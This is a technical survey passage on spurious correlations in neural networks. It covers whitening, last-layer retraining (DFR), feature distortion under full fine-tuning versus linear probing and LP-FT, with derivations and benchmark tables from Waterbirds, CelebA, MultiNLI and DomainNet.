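A probe can therefore rely on a high-variance direction with only a small weight. Holstege and colleagues simulated 1,000 training examples in which the spurious feature was five times as strong as the core feature and agreed with the label 90% of the time. They then added pure noise features. With enough of these, an ordinary probe used the spurious feature to classify the majority examples and the noise to fit the minority examples, but fitting the noise didn't help on new data.

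### What whitening changes

Whitening removes the advantage that strong features have over weak ones. It centres the features, rotates them onto their principal components and divides each component by its standard deviation, so the components are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. It requires no group labels or knowledge of what the spurious feature is.

For their simulated data, Holstege and colleagues prove what a max-margin probe does after whitening. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the spurious attribute and the label, and let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the noise in each of the two features. When there are more noise features than examples, and both numbers grow, the effects of the core and spurious features approach

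$$\frac{\zeta - \rho^2}{\zeta^2 - \rho^2} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{\rho\,\sigma^2}{\zeta^2 - \rho^2}, \qquad \zeta = 1 + \sigma^2.$$

Their simulation uses $\rho = 0.8$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, which gives 0.97 and 0.02. The strength of the spurious feature no longer appears in either expression.

These limits are the coefficients that ordinary least squares would give the two features with unlimited data. Whitening is therefore unlikely to help when the spurious feature is the better predictor, as in the 90%/95% example in the first section.

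On real data, whitening helped with images and made no significant difference with text. The image experiments used a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on Waterbirds and on CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and the spurious feature is gender. A probe on whitened features had significantly higher worst-group accuracy on both datasets, by 13.5 points on Waterbirds. Scaling each coordinate separately to unit variance, which leaves the correlations in place, was 23.6 points worse than whitening on Waterbirds. The text experiment used the language model BERT, fine-tuned on MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither. The spurious features are negation words such as "never", which mostly appear in contradictions.

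Whitening shifted the MultiNLI probe towards lower-variance directions, but the probe's worst-group accuracy stayed about the same. This may be because negation isn't a high-variance direction in BERT's features, or because the task partly requires it. Whitening relies on the spurious features having high variance, and it provides no way to check whether they do.

### Are the spurious features already strong after pretraining?

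Holstege and colleagues fine-tuned their networks on the biased data before fitting the probes, so their results don't show how strongly a network represents a spurious feature after pretraining alone. Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023) came closer to measuring this in an earlier workshop paper, *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*. They fitted probes for Waterbirds to three networks that had never trained on that dataset. The table gives their results for a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet.

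| Features given to the probe | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| All 2,048 | 60.2% |
| First 20 principal components | 51.3% |
| 100 coordinates that respond most to the bird rather than the background | 67.7% |
| Part related to the label, after linear separation | 78.7% |
| First 20 principal components of that part | 81.7% |
| All 2,048, with a probe trained on evenly split backgrounds | 82.9% |

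Keeping only the 20 strongest directions lowered worst-group accuracy by about 9 points but average accuracy by only 1.4. One would expect this if the strongest directions carry a lot of information about the background. The last row shows that the same frozen features could support a much better classifier, so most of the gap between 60% and 83% comes from how the probe weights them.

Deleting some coordinates isn't always enough to remove the background. When the researchers randomly rotated the features before selecting coordinates in the same way, worst-group accuracy was 55.8%, so the original coordinates did separate bird from background to some extent. But selecting coordinates didn't help for DINOv2, a network pretrained without labels, probably because its individual coordinates mix the two. The linear separation in the table, which splits the features into a part that predicts the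 label, a part that predicts the background and a remainder, worked better. To learn this split, the researchers needed a background label for every training image, and they repeated images from the smaller groups until all groups were the same size.

Darbinyan and colleagues trained their probes to convergence without a penalty, but they note that stochastic gradient descent with early stopping can find probes with better worst-group accuracy. This complicates the argument about variance, because the small example predicts the opposite if the background is a strong direction. A likely reason is that early stopping also prevents a probe from fitting the minority images through weak, noisy directions. Regularisation can therefore raise or lower reliance on a spurious feature, depending on which effect is larger.

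### Retraining the output layer of a biased network

Full fine-tuning on biased data could damage the features as well as the weighting. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this in 2022 with a method they call Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR). They train the whole network on the biased data, then discard the output layer, freeze everything else and fit a logistic regression to the features of a small held-out set with equally many examples from each group. A penalty on the absolute values of the regression weights sets many of them to exactly zero. They repeat the fit on ten random balanced subsets and average the weights.

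The balanced set for Waterbirds has only about 500 images, yet worst-group accuracy rose by 18 points. The table compares DFR with Sagawa and colleagues' group DRO, which trains the whole network with extra weight on the group that currently has the highest loss.

| Dataset | Ordinary fine-tuning | After DFR | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
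| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

The gain comes with lower accuracy in distribution, where the spurious feature is useful. Average accuracy on Waterbirds, weighted by the training proportions, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%.

The balanced examples also work better if the network hasn't trained on them. On CelebA, reusing training examples for the balanced set gave 80.7%, compared with 88.3% for held-out ones. Leaving the minority groups out of the first stage and using those examples only to refit the output layer gave 89.0%. This suggests that the network had memorised the minority examples it trained on, which would make them a poor guide to which features work on new images.

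Further experiments on Waterbirds support the idea that the two kinds of feature stay fairly separate. The network's score for an image was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. The researchers also reversed the task, making the background the label and the bird the spurious feature. Worst-group accuracy rose from 77.4% to 93.1% when they removed the birds from the test images, so the problem doesn't depend on backgrounds being easier to learn than birds.

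### Decoding a feature that the network ignores

The hardest cases for DFR are networks that seem to ignore the core feature completely. Kirichenko and colleagues produced such networks by training a ResNet-20 on Dominoes images, starting from random weights rather than fine-tuning a pretrained model. Each image stacks two pictures, as in the digit-and-photograph experiments of Shah and colleagues. The top half was the spurious feature, a handwritten zero or one. The bottom half determined the label and showed a seven or a nine, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck.

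When the top half matched the label in every training image, worst-group accuracy was 0%. The network followed the top digit even when it contradicted the bottom picture. But a new output layer fitted to balanced data reached 99% on the worst group for sevens and nines, and also did well for coats and dresses. So the features must have contained information about the bottom picture that the original output layer didn't use.

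The network may not have learned this information because it was relevant to the task. As a check, the researchers trained a network to recognise only the top digits and then refitted its output layer to classify the bottom pictures. It reached 92.5% for sevens and nines, 92.1% for coats and dresses, and 61.4% for cars and trucks. For clothes and vehicles, it did about as well as the network trained on the complete images with a perfect correlation. Features that a network learns for zeros and ones evidently also help it classify other simple shapes.

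The evidence is stronger when the correlation is high but imperfect. With 95% or 99% agreement, decoding from the network trained on complete images beat the check on all three kinds of picture. In a separate experiment with coloured digits and 99.5% agreement, refitting raised worst-group accuracy from 0% to 80.4%. The same network trained without any correlation reached 94.5%, so some information about the digits was missing or hard to extract. In the previous section's XOR simulations, the core and spurious features ended up in different neurons, which shows how a network could learn both.

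### Is robust training only a better output layer?

If ordinary training already learns the core features, methods such as group DRO may gain most of their advantage in the last layer. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko et al., 2022) tested this by refitting the output layer of every network on the same balanced data, so that any remaining difference must come from the features. It compared ordinary training with group DRO and two simpler methods that reweight groups or classes, on four image datasets and two text datasets.

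On Waterbirds, refitting the output layer raised worst-group accuracy from 68.8% to 91.1% for ordinary training, but lowered it slightly for group DRO, from 90.6% to 90.0%. After refitting, no robust method beat ordinary training by more than one or two points on any dataset, although the researchers had tuned group DRO much more carefully. Refitting didn't improve the best group DRO networks, whose output layers were already close to the best available. The exception was a satellite dataset whose refitting images came from later years than its training images.

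Some effects of regularisation were also in the last layer. On CelebA, networks trained without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) had the lowest worst-group accuracy before refitting and the highest after it. Group DRO networks that trained for too long lost much of their worst-group accuracy, and refitting restored it.

These results are good evidence about the datasets tested, but they can't show that ordinary training learns core features as well as any method could, because all the methods might miss the same information.

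### When training makes the features worse

Ye and colleagues argue that DFR works only if the core feature is less noisy than the spurious one. Their model is a two-layer linear network,

$$f(x) = xWb,$$

where $W$ produces the features and $b$ is the output layer. The training data follow the noise model from the first section, with core noise of variance $\eta_{\text{core}}^2$ and spurious noise of variance $\eta_{\text{spu}}^2$. At test time, the spurious inputs contain only their noise. Both layers start from random weights and train on unlimited data with infinitely small steps. After that, $b$ alone is refitted to data from the test distribution.

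A network with a single feature shows why noise matters. Training leads to the split given in the first section, with share $\alpha = \eta_{\text{spu}}^2/(\eta_{\text{core}}^2 + \eta_{\text{spu}}^2)$ on the core signal and $1-\alpha$ on the spurious input. Both are now in one feature, so a new output layer can rescale the mixture but can't separate it. To bring the core signal back to full strength, the output layer has to multiply the feature by $1/\alpha$. This also amplifies the spurious noise, whose variance becomes

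$$\left(\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\right)^2 \eta_{\text{spu}}^2 = \frac{\eta_{\text{core}}^4}{\eta_{\text{spu}}^2}.$$

Relative to the unavoidable error $\eta_{\text{core}}^2$, the extra error is $\eta_{\text{core}}^2/\eta_{\text{spu}}^2$. The paper's first theorem gives the same factor for networks with many features. If $\eta_{\text{core}} < \eta_{\text{spu}}$, then after training for time $t$ and refitting the output layer,

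$$L_{\text{test}} \le \left(1 + \frac{\eta_{\text{core}}^2}{\eta_{\text{spu}}^2}\right) L^* + O(1/t),$$

where $L^*$ is the lowest possible test error. If $\eta_{\text{core}} > \eta_{\text{spu}}$, the second theorem gives a lower bound in the limit of long training:

$$\frac{L_{\text{test}}}{L^*} \ge 1 + \frac{\kappa}{2}\,\frac{\eta_{\text{core}}^2}{\eta_{\text{spu}}^2}.$$

Here $\kappa$ is between 0 and 1 and depends on the inputs and the trained weights. Refitting gives the best possible classifier when the core features have no noise, but the result can be far from the best when they are very noisy.

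Both theorems concern training from scratch and compare the result with the best possible error rather than with pretrained features. To compare fine-tuned features with pretrained ones, Ye and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 on Dominoes images, with vehicles as the core feature and digits as the spurious one, and gave wrong labels to between 0% and 20% of each. They then refitted the output layer on both sets of features. Fine-tuning improved accuracy by 6.7 points when the core feature was less noisy than the spurious one, but reduced it by 12 points at the opposite extreme, where the core feature was noisier.

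Wrong labels can harm training even without a spurious feature, so the theory wouldn't be confirmed if the benefit of fine-tuning shrank only as core noise increased. But the benefit also shrank when the researchers held core noise fixed and made the digits more reliable, which damage from wrong labels alone wouldn't explain.

On Waterbirds, where the background is wrong 5% of the time, fine-tuning began to hurt once the core noise reached 6%, close to the threshold predicted by the theory. On CelebA, with a spurious noise of 6%, fine-tuning still improved worst-group accuracy by half a point when the core noise was 10%. The benefit shrank as noise increased, as predicted, but fine-tuning did not become harmful at the theory's threshold.

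Freeze then Train, the remedy named in the paper's title, freezes the leading principal components of the pretrained features so that training on the labels can't change them, and fine-tunes a second copy of the network to supply the remaining features. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds after refitting the output layer. The groups here depend only on the background, so the figures aren't comparable with those above.

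| Core noise | Frozen components only | Ordinary fine-tuning | Freeze then Train, a quarter frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93.2% | 95.0% | 94.5% |
| 6% | 93.0% | 90.8% | 92.8% |
| 10% | 93.1% | 87.6% | 92.4% |

The frozen components do well in Ye and colleagues' experiment, although Darbinyan and colleagues found that the leading components of a pretrained network encode the background. The results differ because the output layers were fitted to different data. Darbinyan and colleagues used the biased training set, while Ye and colleagues used images in which background and label were unrelated, so their output layer gave little weight to the strong background directions.

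### A test on skin images

In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied DFR to classifying skin lesions as malignant or benign. In the training set, 46% of the benign images show a coloured patch stuck to the patient's skin, and no malignant image does. The researchers pasted patches into malignant images to create the missing group for refitting and testing.

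| Group | Before DFR | After DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

The paper reports the change for the group that had the lowest accuracy before DFR, which improved by 21 points. The lowest accuracy across all groups rose by only 13 points, because benign lesions without patches became the worst group.

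The researchers also looked at which parts of the image activated individual neurons. DFR had set 96% of the output weights to zero, and some of the neurons it dropped responded mainly to the patch. But some of the neurons it kept responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. If that pattern is common, it matches Ye and colleagues' model, where one feature mixes core and spurious information and an output layer can't separate them. The evidence is example activation maps from one dataset, and Le and colleagues caution that such maps may be inaccurate.

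The accuracies are weak evidence about patches. Before DFR, the network did about equally well on malignant images with and without a pasted patch, so the patches can't explain why it missed over a third of the malignant lesions. A more likely cause is that the training set has more than seven benign images for every malignant one. Refitting on balanced data would correct for this by making the network predict "malignant" more often, which is consistent with the drop in accuracy on benign lesions without patches. After DFR, the network was also more accurate on images with patches in both classes. Real patches appear only on benign lesions and pasted ones only on malignant lesions, so the new output layer may have learned to tell them apart.

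### What has to be in the features already

A new output layer can use a core feature only if the network learned it during pretraining or fine-tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues separated the contributions of pretraining and fine-tuning by refitting the output layer on three sets of ResNet-50 features.

| Features | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on ImageNet only | 88.7% | 73.1% |
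| Trained from scratch on the biased data | 53.9% | 85.0% |
| Pretrained, then fine-tuned on the biased data | 92.9% | 88.3% |

On Waterbirds, most of the useful information came from pretraining. With fewer than 5,000 training images, a network trained from scratch didn't learn to recognise birds well enough for any output layer to succeed. On CelebA, which has over 160,000 training images, the network learned most of what it needed from the biased data.

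Izmailov and colleagues found the same difference with larger networks. ConvNeXt Large, pretrained on a bigger version of ImageNet that includes many of the Waterbirds species, reached 94.0% accuracy on the worst group without fine-tuning its features and 94.3% with fine-tuning. They concluded that Waterbirds shouldn't be the main test of feature learning. On CelebA, satellite images and chest X-rays, training on the task's own data improved the features of every network they tried.

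This largely reconciles the successes of DFR with the failures that Ye and colleagues found. In Waterbirds, pretraining had already supplied good bird features, and the bird is also the more reliable cue. Ye and colleagues put the spurious noise in the original CelebA data at 42%, so hair colour is far more reliable than gender. The theory therefore predicts that refitting will work on both benchmarks. Refitting is more likely to fail when the labels follow the core feature less closely than the spurious one, or when fine-tuning has to teach a difficult core feature from data in which the spurious one always matches the label, as it did with the Dominoes images of cars and trucks.

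Izmailov and colleagues also measured how well a balanced probe could predict the spurious feature before and after fine-tuning. They found no consistent change on Waterbirds or the satellite images, and on CelebA gender became harder to predict in many of the networks. Fine-tuning on biased data therefore doesn't generally add information about the spurious feature, but it could still make that feature stronger. If the variance along the background direction doubled, a balanced probe might predict the background no better than before, but the output layer could get the same effect from it with half the squared weight.

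## Why can updating every layer do worse than training only the output layer?

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) found in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* that full fine-tuning often does worse than a linear probe, which trains only the output layer, when the new data differ a lot from the fine-tuning data. This is surprising because full fine-tuning usually fits the fine-tuning data better, and it can reach any classifier that a linear probe can by leaving the features as they are.

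The proposed explanation is feature distortion. Fine-tuning changes the features of inputs that resemble the training data more than those of other inputs. The output layer adapts to the changed features, so its weights are wrong for the features that changed less. The proof of this covers only a very simple network, but it applies to fine-tuning itself rather than training from scratch.

### A linear network with two layers

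The network computes

$$f(x) = v^\top B x,$$

where $x$ has $d$ coordinates, the matrix $B$ turns them into $k$ features, and $v$ contains the output weights. The true rule has the same form, $y = v_\star^\top B_\star x$, with no noise, and it holds both in and out of distribution. Pretraining supplies a matrix $B_0$ close to $B_\star$. The rows of both matrices have length 1 and are at right angles to each other.

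The training inputs, which are the rows of a matrix $X$, span a subspace $S$ with $m$ dimensions, where $m < d - k$. The paper suggests $d = 10{,}000$ input coordinates, $k = 100$ features and $m = 5{,}000$ as typical sizes, so the fine-tuning data spans only half of the input dimensions. Many settings of the weights fit that data perfectly, and which one training reaches depends on the initial weights.

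Kumar and colleagues train with infinitely small steps on the squared error. If $r = XB^\top v - Y$ is the vector of errors on the training examples, the two layers change as

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = -2BX^\top r, \qquad \frac{dB}{dt} = -2\,v\,r^\top X.$$

The expression for $B$ ends in $X$. If a direction $u$ is perpendicular to every training input, then $Xu = 0$, so $Bu$ never changes. Fine-tuning therefore leaves the pretrained features unchanged in every direction that the fine-tuning data don't contain.

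The equations also tie the two layers together. The matrices $vv^\top$ and $BB^\top$ have the same rate of change, namely $-2(BX^\top r v^\top + v r^\top X B^\top)$, so their difference stays constant:

$$vv^\top - BB^\top = v_0v_0^\top - B_0B_0^\top.$$

Because this balance is conserved, the output weights can't grow unless the features do too. But features can only change within $S$, so growing output weights force the features in $S$ away from those outside it.

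### The two-dimensional case

The effect appears even with two input coordinates and one feature. Suppose the true rule is $(0.8, 0.6)$ and pretraining was perfect, so the pretrained feature points in that direction. The only training input is $(1, 0)$, with label 0.8. The output weight $v$ starts at 0.

A linear probe leaves the feature unchanged and learns $v = 1$, which fits the training example. Its predictor is $(0.8, 0.6)$, so it is also correct in the direction absent from the training data.

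Full fine-tuning changes the feature to $(b_1, b_2)$. The second coordinate stays at 0.6 because the training input has nothing in that direction. The balance law gives $b_1^2 - v^2 = 0.64$, and fitting the training example requires $v b_1 = 0.8$. Combining the two gives

$$v^4 + 0.64\,v^2 - 0.64 = 0,$$

so $v \approx 0.74$ and $b_1 \approx 1.09$. The final predictor is $v \cdot (b_1, 0.6) \approx (0.80, 0.44)$, which has an error of about 0.16 in the unseen direction. The feature's first coordinate grew and did part of the fitting, so the output weight stopped short of 1, but the second coordinate needed it to reach 1.

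Stopping early doesn't help here because the output weight rises steadily from 0 to 0.74, so the error in the unseen direction is smallest at the end of training.

The starting value of the output weight determines how large the error is. Every row of the table fits the training example exactly.

| Output weight at the start | At the end | Final predictor | Error in the unseen direction |
|---|---|---|---|
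| −1 | −1 | (0.80, −0.60) | 1.20 |
| 0 | 0.74 | (0.80, 0.44) | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | (0.80, 0.48) | 0.12 |
| 1 (the probe's solution) | 1 | (0.80, 0.60) | 0 |
| 2 | 1.88 | (0.80, 1.13) | 0.53 |

In the first row, the output weight starts with the wrong sign. Training corrects the prediction by reversing the sign of the feature's first coordinate, which leaves the second coordinate with the wrong sign.

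### The general theorem

Theorem 3.3 gives a lower bound on the OOD error of full fine-tuning at every time $t$ during training:

$$\sqrt{L_{\text{ood}}(t)} \ \ge\ \sqrt{\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)}\left(\frac{\cos\theta_{\max}(R_0, S^\perp)}{\sqrt{k}} \cdot \frac{\min(\varphi,\ \varphi^2/\|w_\star\|)}{(1+\|w_\star\|)^2} - \epsilon\right).$$

- $L_{\text{ood}}$ is the mean squared error on the OOD data. $\Sigma = E[xx^\top]$ describes how those data spread out, and $\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is the spread in the direction where it is smallest. The theorem needs this to be positive, so the OOD data must include directions that the training data lack.
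- $R_0$ is the space of input directions that the pretrained features respond to, and $S^\perp$ is the space of unseen directions. To find the cosine, take each unit vector in $R_0$, measure how much of its length lies in $S^\perp$, and keep the smallest value. It is 0 if the training data fully cover some direction that the features use. In the two-dimensional case it is 0.6.
- $\varphi^2 = |(v_0^\top v_\star)^2 - (v_\star^\top v_\star)^2|$ measures how far the output layer starts from the correct one. It is large for an output layer that starts at zero, and usually large for a random one.
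- $w_\star = B_\star^\top v_\star$ is the true rule written as a single vector.
- $\epsilon$ is the error in the pretrained features. It carries a minus sign because this error and the one from fine-tuning might happen to cancel, though the paper considers that very unlikely.

In the proof, features in unseen directions stay as they were, so the network can only predict correctly in those directions if $v$ gets close to $v_\star$. But if $v$ moves that far from its starting point, the balance law forces the features within $S$ to change a lot, making the network wrong on inputs like the training data. In the two-dimensional case, an output weight of 1 would require $b_1 \approx 1.28$, so the network would predict 1.28 for the training example instead of 0.8.

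With no feature error and $\Sigma$ equal to the identity, the formula gives 0.15 for the two-dimensional case, where the actual error is 0.16. (That case has one input dimension too few to meet the formal conditions, but the argument still works.) Such a close match is unlikely in general because the proof drops universal constants. For an output weight that starts at −1, the formula gives 0 because $\varphi$ ignores signs, although the actual error is 1.2. The bound also weakens quickly as features are added. With 100 features, a true rule of length 1 and an output layer that starts at zero, it is at most $0.025 - \epsilon$, so it is useful only if the pretrained features are almost perfect.

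For that reason, the comparison with probing is a statement about a limit. Theorem 3.5 shows that, under mild conditions on the angles between the subspaces,

$$\frac{L_{\text{ood}}(\text{linear probe})}{L_{\text{ood}}(\text{fine-tuning at time } t)} \to 0 \quad \text{as } B_0 \to B_\star,$$

with probability tending to 1 and for every $t$. The square root of the probe's OOD error is at most proportional to $\epsilon$, so it vanishes as the features improve, while the fine-tuning error doesn't. In distribution, the ranking reverses. If the pretrained features are slightly wrong, no output layer can fit the training data exactly, but full fine-tuning can correct the features and fit them.

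### Why probe first and then fine-tune?

The theorem suggests a remedy. If the problem comes from starting full fine-tuning with a bad output layer, one can first train a linear probe and start from its output layer instead. Other researchers had already used this two-step procedure, called LP-FT, but not to improve OOD accuracy.

Proposition 3.7 covers the case of perfect pretrained features. Full fine-tuning has a positive OOD error throughout training if the output layer starts at random, but the error is always zero if it starts from the probe. The probe already fits the training data exactly, so the gradient is zero and fine-tuning changes nothing. Kumar and colleagues call this a first-cut result. They couldn't prove an upper bound on the error of LP-FT when the features are imperfect, which is the case that matters in practice. The result is also limited to linear networks. An account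 of LP-FT based on the neural tangent kernel, discussed in the next section, goes further.

### The experiments on ten datasets

Kumar and colleagues compared the three methods on ten shifts between training and test images. They used ResNet-50s for most shifts and a larger vision transformer for ImageNet. The pretraining methods included MoCo-v2, which uses images without labels, and CLIP, which uses images paired with text. They chose learning rates and stopping points by in-distribution accuracy. The in-distribution averages cover six training sets, and the out-of-distribution averages cover ten test sets.

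| Test data | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, ID | 85.1% | 82.9% | 85.7% |
| Average, OOD | 59.3% | 66.2% | 68.9% |
| DomainNet: trained on sketches, tested on photographs, clip art and paintings | 55.5% | 79.7% | 80.7% |
| Living-17: trained on some kinds of bear, cat and so on, tested on others | 77.8% | 82.2% | 82.6% |
| STL: trained on CIFAR-10, tested on the same classes from another collection | 82.4% | 85.1% | 90.7% |
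| CIFAR-10.1: a close replica of CIFAR-10 | 92.3% | 82.7% | 93.5% |

Probing had higher OOD accuracy than full fine-tuning on eight of the ten test sets. The two exceptions, CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, are the ones designed to replicate the training data closely, which fits the theory. But the average gap comes mostly from DomainNet and two difficult versions of ImageNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. Probing was ahead by 18 to 24 points on those three, and by about 1 point on average on the other seven.

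Full fine-tuning was still much better than no pretraining. In Kumar and colleagues' conference slides, a network trained from scratch reaches 58.2% OOD accuracy on Living-17, about 20 points below the fine-tuned one.

They also tested two of the theory's more specific predictions. One is that full fine-tuning never passes through a good solution on the way to a worse one, so stopping early would not close the gap, as it should if the problem were simply overfitting to the training distribution. They chose the learning rate and stopping point for OOD accuracy, using test labels that would be unavailable in practice. As predicted, the gap remained: full fine-tuning rose only to 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for probing.

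The other prediction is that features change more for ID images than for OOD images. On Living-17, full fine-tuning moved the features of ID images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of OOD images by 0.0167. The difference is in the predicted direction and well outside the measurement error, but the OOD features still moved 89% as far, whereas features in unseen directions don't move at all in the linear model. Some movement is expected, because pictures of polar bears share a lot with pictures of black bears. We can't tell from these distances whether so small a difference explains a gap of over 4 points in accuracy. With LP-FT, the features moved 0.0011 for ID images and 0.0009 for OOD images, between 17 and 19 times less than with full fine-tuning.

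### What this implies for a spurious cue

On its own, the theorem implies very little about spurious cues, because it concerns directions absent from the fine-tuning data, and the background in Waterbirds is in every training image. In the linear model, if full fine-tuning converges, the resulting model predicts correctly on every input in the span of the training data. If the bird and the background both vary and don't always match, both of their directions lie in that span, so the model eventually gives the background no weight.

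To apply the theorem to a spurious cue, we must also assume that the core feature and the cue always change together in the fine-tuning data. The direction in which they disagree is then unseen. For example, suppose each input has a core coordinate $c$ and a spurious coordinate $s$, and the label is $c$. In the fine-tuning data, $s$ always equals $c$, and both take values $\pm 1$. The network again has one feature, and its output weight starts at 0.

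Suppose the pretrained feature is $(1, 0)$, so it ignores the cue completely. Because $c$ and $s$ are always equal, each step of fine-tuning adds the same amount to both coordinates. The feature becomes $(1 + a, a)$, and the two conditions from before are now

$$v(1 + 2a) = 1, \qquad v^2 = (1+a)^2 + a^2 - 1.$$

The solution is $a \approx 0.21$ and $v \approx 0.71$. The next table gives the weights on the core feature and the cue for this start and two others.

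| Pretrained feature (core, cue) | After probing | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.00, 0.00 | 0.85, 0.15 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.43, 0.57 | 0.44, 0.56 |
| (0, 1) | 0.00, 1.00 | 0.15, 0.85 |

Probing keeps whatever mixture pretraining supplied, while full fine-tuning moves it towards an equal split. Full fine-tuning therefore makes the network rely on the cue if the pretrained feature was good, and reduces that reliance if the feature was bad. LP-FT ends in the same place as probing in all three rows because the probe already fits the training data, which leaves no gradient for fine-tuning. In the last row, LP-FT therefore preserves complete reliance on the cue.

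The distortion in the first row is also fairly mild. When the cue contradicts the core feature, the output shrinks from 1 to 0.71 but keeps the correct sign, so the classification would still be correct.

When the correlation is 95% instead of 100%, the training data contain some examples that break it, and the linear model predicts no lasting reliance on the spurious feature. To explain harm by distortion in this case, we also have to assume that training stops before these rare examples have had their full effect, or that the network memorises them. Both assumptions are plausible for large networks, but neither is part of the theorem. The theorem guarantees that fine-tuning gets some unseen directions wrong, but it doesn't identify which ones. Kumar and colleagues only conjecture that fine-tuning gets all of them wrong.

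Freezing the features doesn't reliably prevent a model from relying on spurious ones either, as the Waterbirds probes showed. *GRIT* (2025) makes the same point and proposes removing unstable directions from the features before fitting a predictor.

### A test with a planted cue

Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2023) compared the methods on data with a known spurious cue in *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation Using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias*. They paired each CIFAR-10 image, which determined the label, with a handwritten digit, as in the stacked images of Shah and colleagues. Each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes had its own digit, which appeared with it in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training examples.

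All three methods started from a ResNet-50 pretrained with MoCo-v2 on ImageNet. For the OOD tests, Trivedi and colleagues replaced the CIFAR-10 images with STL images and either kept the digits matched to the classes or paired them at random. Both tests use STL images, so the drop in accuracy from matched to random digits is a fairly direct measure of reliance on the digit. Each table cell gives the accuracy with random digits, followed by the drop in points.

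| Method | 95% correlation | 99% correlation | 100% correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 79.1% (12) | 78.6% (15) | 77.0% (18) |
| Full fine-tuning | 60.2% (38) | 36.3% (63) | 27.0% (71) |
| LP-FT | 84.2% (14) | 78.1% (17) | 75.5% (20) |
| Training from scratch | 18.2% (73) | 12.0% (84) | 10.6% (84) |

The fully fine-tuned network relied on the digit clearly more than the linear probe did, but less than a network trained from scratch. Pretraining therefore gave some protection against relying on the digit, and fine-tuning removed only part of that protection.

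The case with perfect correlation matches the first row of the previous example, assuming a network pretrained on photographs represents the CIFAR-10 images much better than the digits. But the effect is far larger than in the linear example, where the classifier still got the mismatched inputs right. At 95% correlation, the effect can't come from an unseen direction alone, since one training example in 20 had a digit that didn't match. Trivedi and colleagues attribute the effect to simplicity bias, in which full fine-tuning learns the easy digit and largely disregards the more complex features that pretraining supplied. The network trained from scratch relied on the digit even more, as expected if the digit is easier to learn.

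They argue that distortion and simplicity bias are separate problems, and that a good method has to limit both. At 95% correlation, LP-FT was more accurate than probing with random digits, and they conclude that a moderate change to the features can reduce simplicity bias. But LP-FT lost slightly more accuracy than probing when the digits were randomized, at every correlation including 95%. Its advantage with random digits therefore seems to come from being better at the task overall, not from relying less on the digit, though the differences of 1 to 2 points are small.

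LP-FT also starts fine-tuning from whatever the probe learned. If the probe fits the training data using the simple feature, little error remains, and fine-tuning may get no gradient towards the complex one. Trivedi and colleagues therefore modified the probing step by training the probe on features with small adversarial changes, training it on features altered to make its predictions less certain, or averaging several sparse probes. With random digits, the modified versions were at least 2 points more accurate than ordinary LP-FT. On real data, the benefits were smaller and less consistent. On Living-17, out-of-distribution accuracy ranged from 81.6% to 82.7% with the modified versions, compared with 82.6% for ordinary LP-FT.

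### Why do some studies find the opposite?

In a more recent comparison, *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, 2025), probing had the lowest OOD robustness of seven methods, at 61%, and full fine-tuning had the highest, at 73%. The other five, including LoRA and BitFit, which trains only the bias terms, were all close to full fine-tuning. Each method adapted a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a set of 14 million labelled images. For the OOD tests, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the model on one of DomainNet's six styles of image and tested it on the others.

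Trivedi and colleagues had also used DomainNet but got the opposite result, with 80.1% for probing and 45.2% for full fine-tuning. The pretrained features are a more likely explanation than the type of shift, since both studies trained on one style of image and tested on others. Trivedi and colleagues used a CLIP network pretrained on 400 million pairs of images and text, which may already have had good features for sketches and paintings. If the ImageNet-21k features were less suitable, full fine-tuning could improve them more and had less risk of damaging useful ones.

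The best evidence for this explanation comes from an experiment in which Kumar and colleagues changed only the pretrained network. On Living-17, they replaced MoCo-v2 with a MoCo-v1 network whose ImageNet accuracy was 10% worse. Probing had beaten full fine-tuning by 4 points in OOD accuracy with MoCo-v2, but with MoCo-v1 it fell to 66%, below full fine-tuning's 71%. This is one network on one dataset, but it is better controlled than any comparison between the papers.

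The DomainNet studies differ in too many other ways to attribute their different results to the features alone. Li and colleagues used a different architecture and reported the peak OOD accuracy reached during training. Choosing the peak favours methods that get worse later, though in Kumar and colleagues' early-stopping test, full fine-tuning still did worse than training only the output layer.

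The amount of training data may matter more. The version of DomainNet that Kumar and colleagues used has only about 20,000 training images, and full fine-tuning did worse than probing there even in distribution, at 84.5% against 89.4%. Trivedi and colleagues found an in-distribution gap of 13 points. Feature distortion predicts the reverse, because full fine-tuning should fit the training distribution better. Ordinary overfitting therefore probably accounts for much of the largest gap in Kumar and colleagues' experiments. Their ImageNet results fit the theory better, because full fine-tuning scored 2 points higher than probing in distribution but 18 points lower on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of the same classes.

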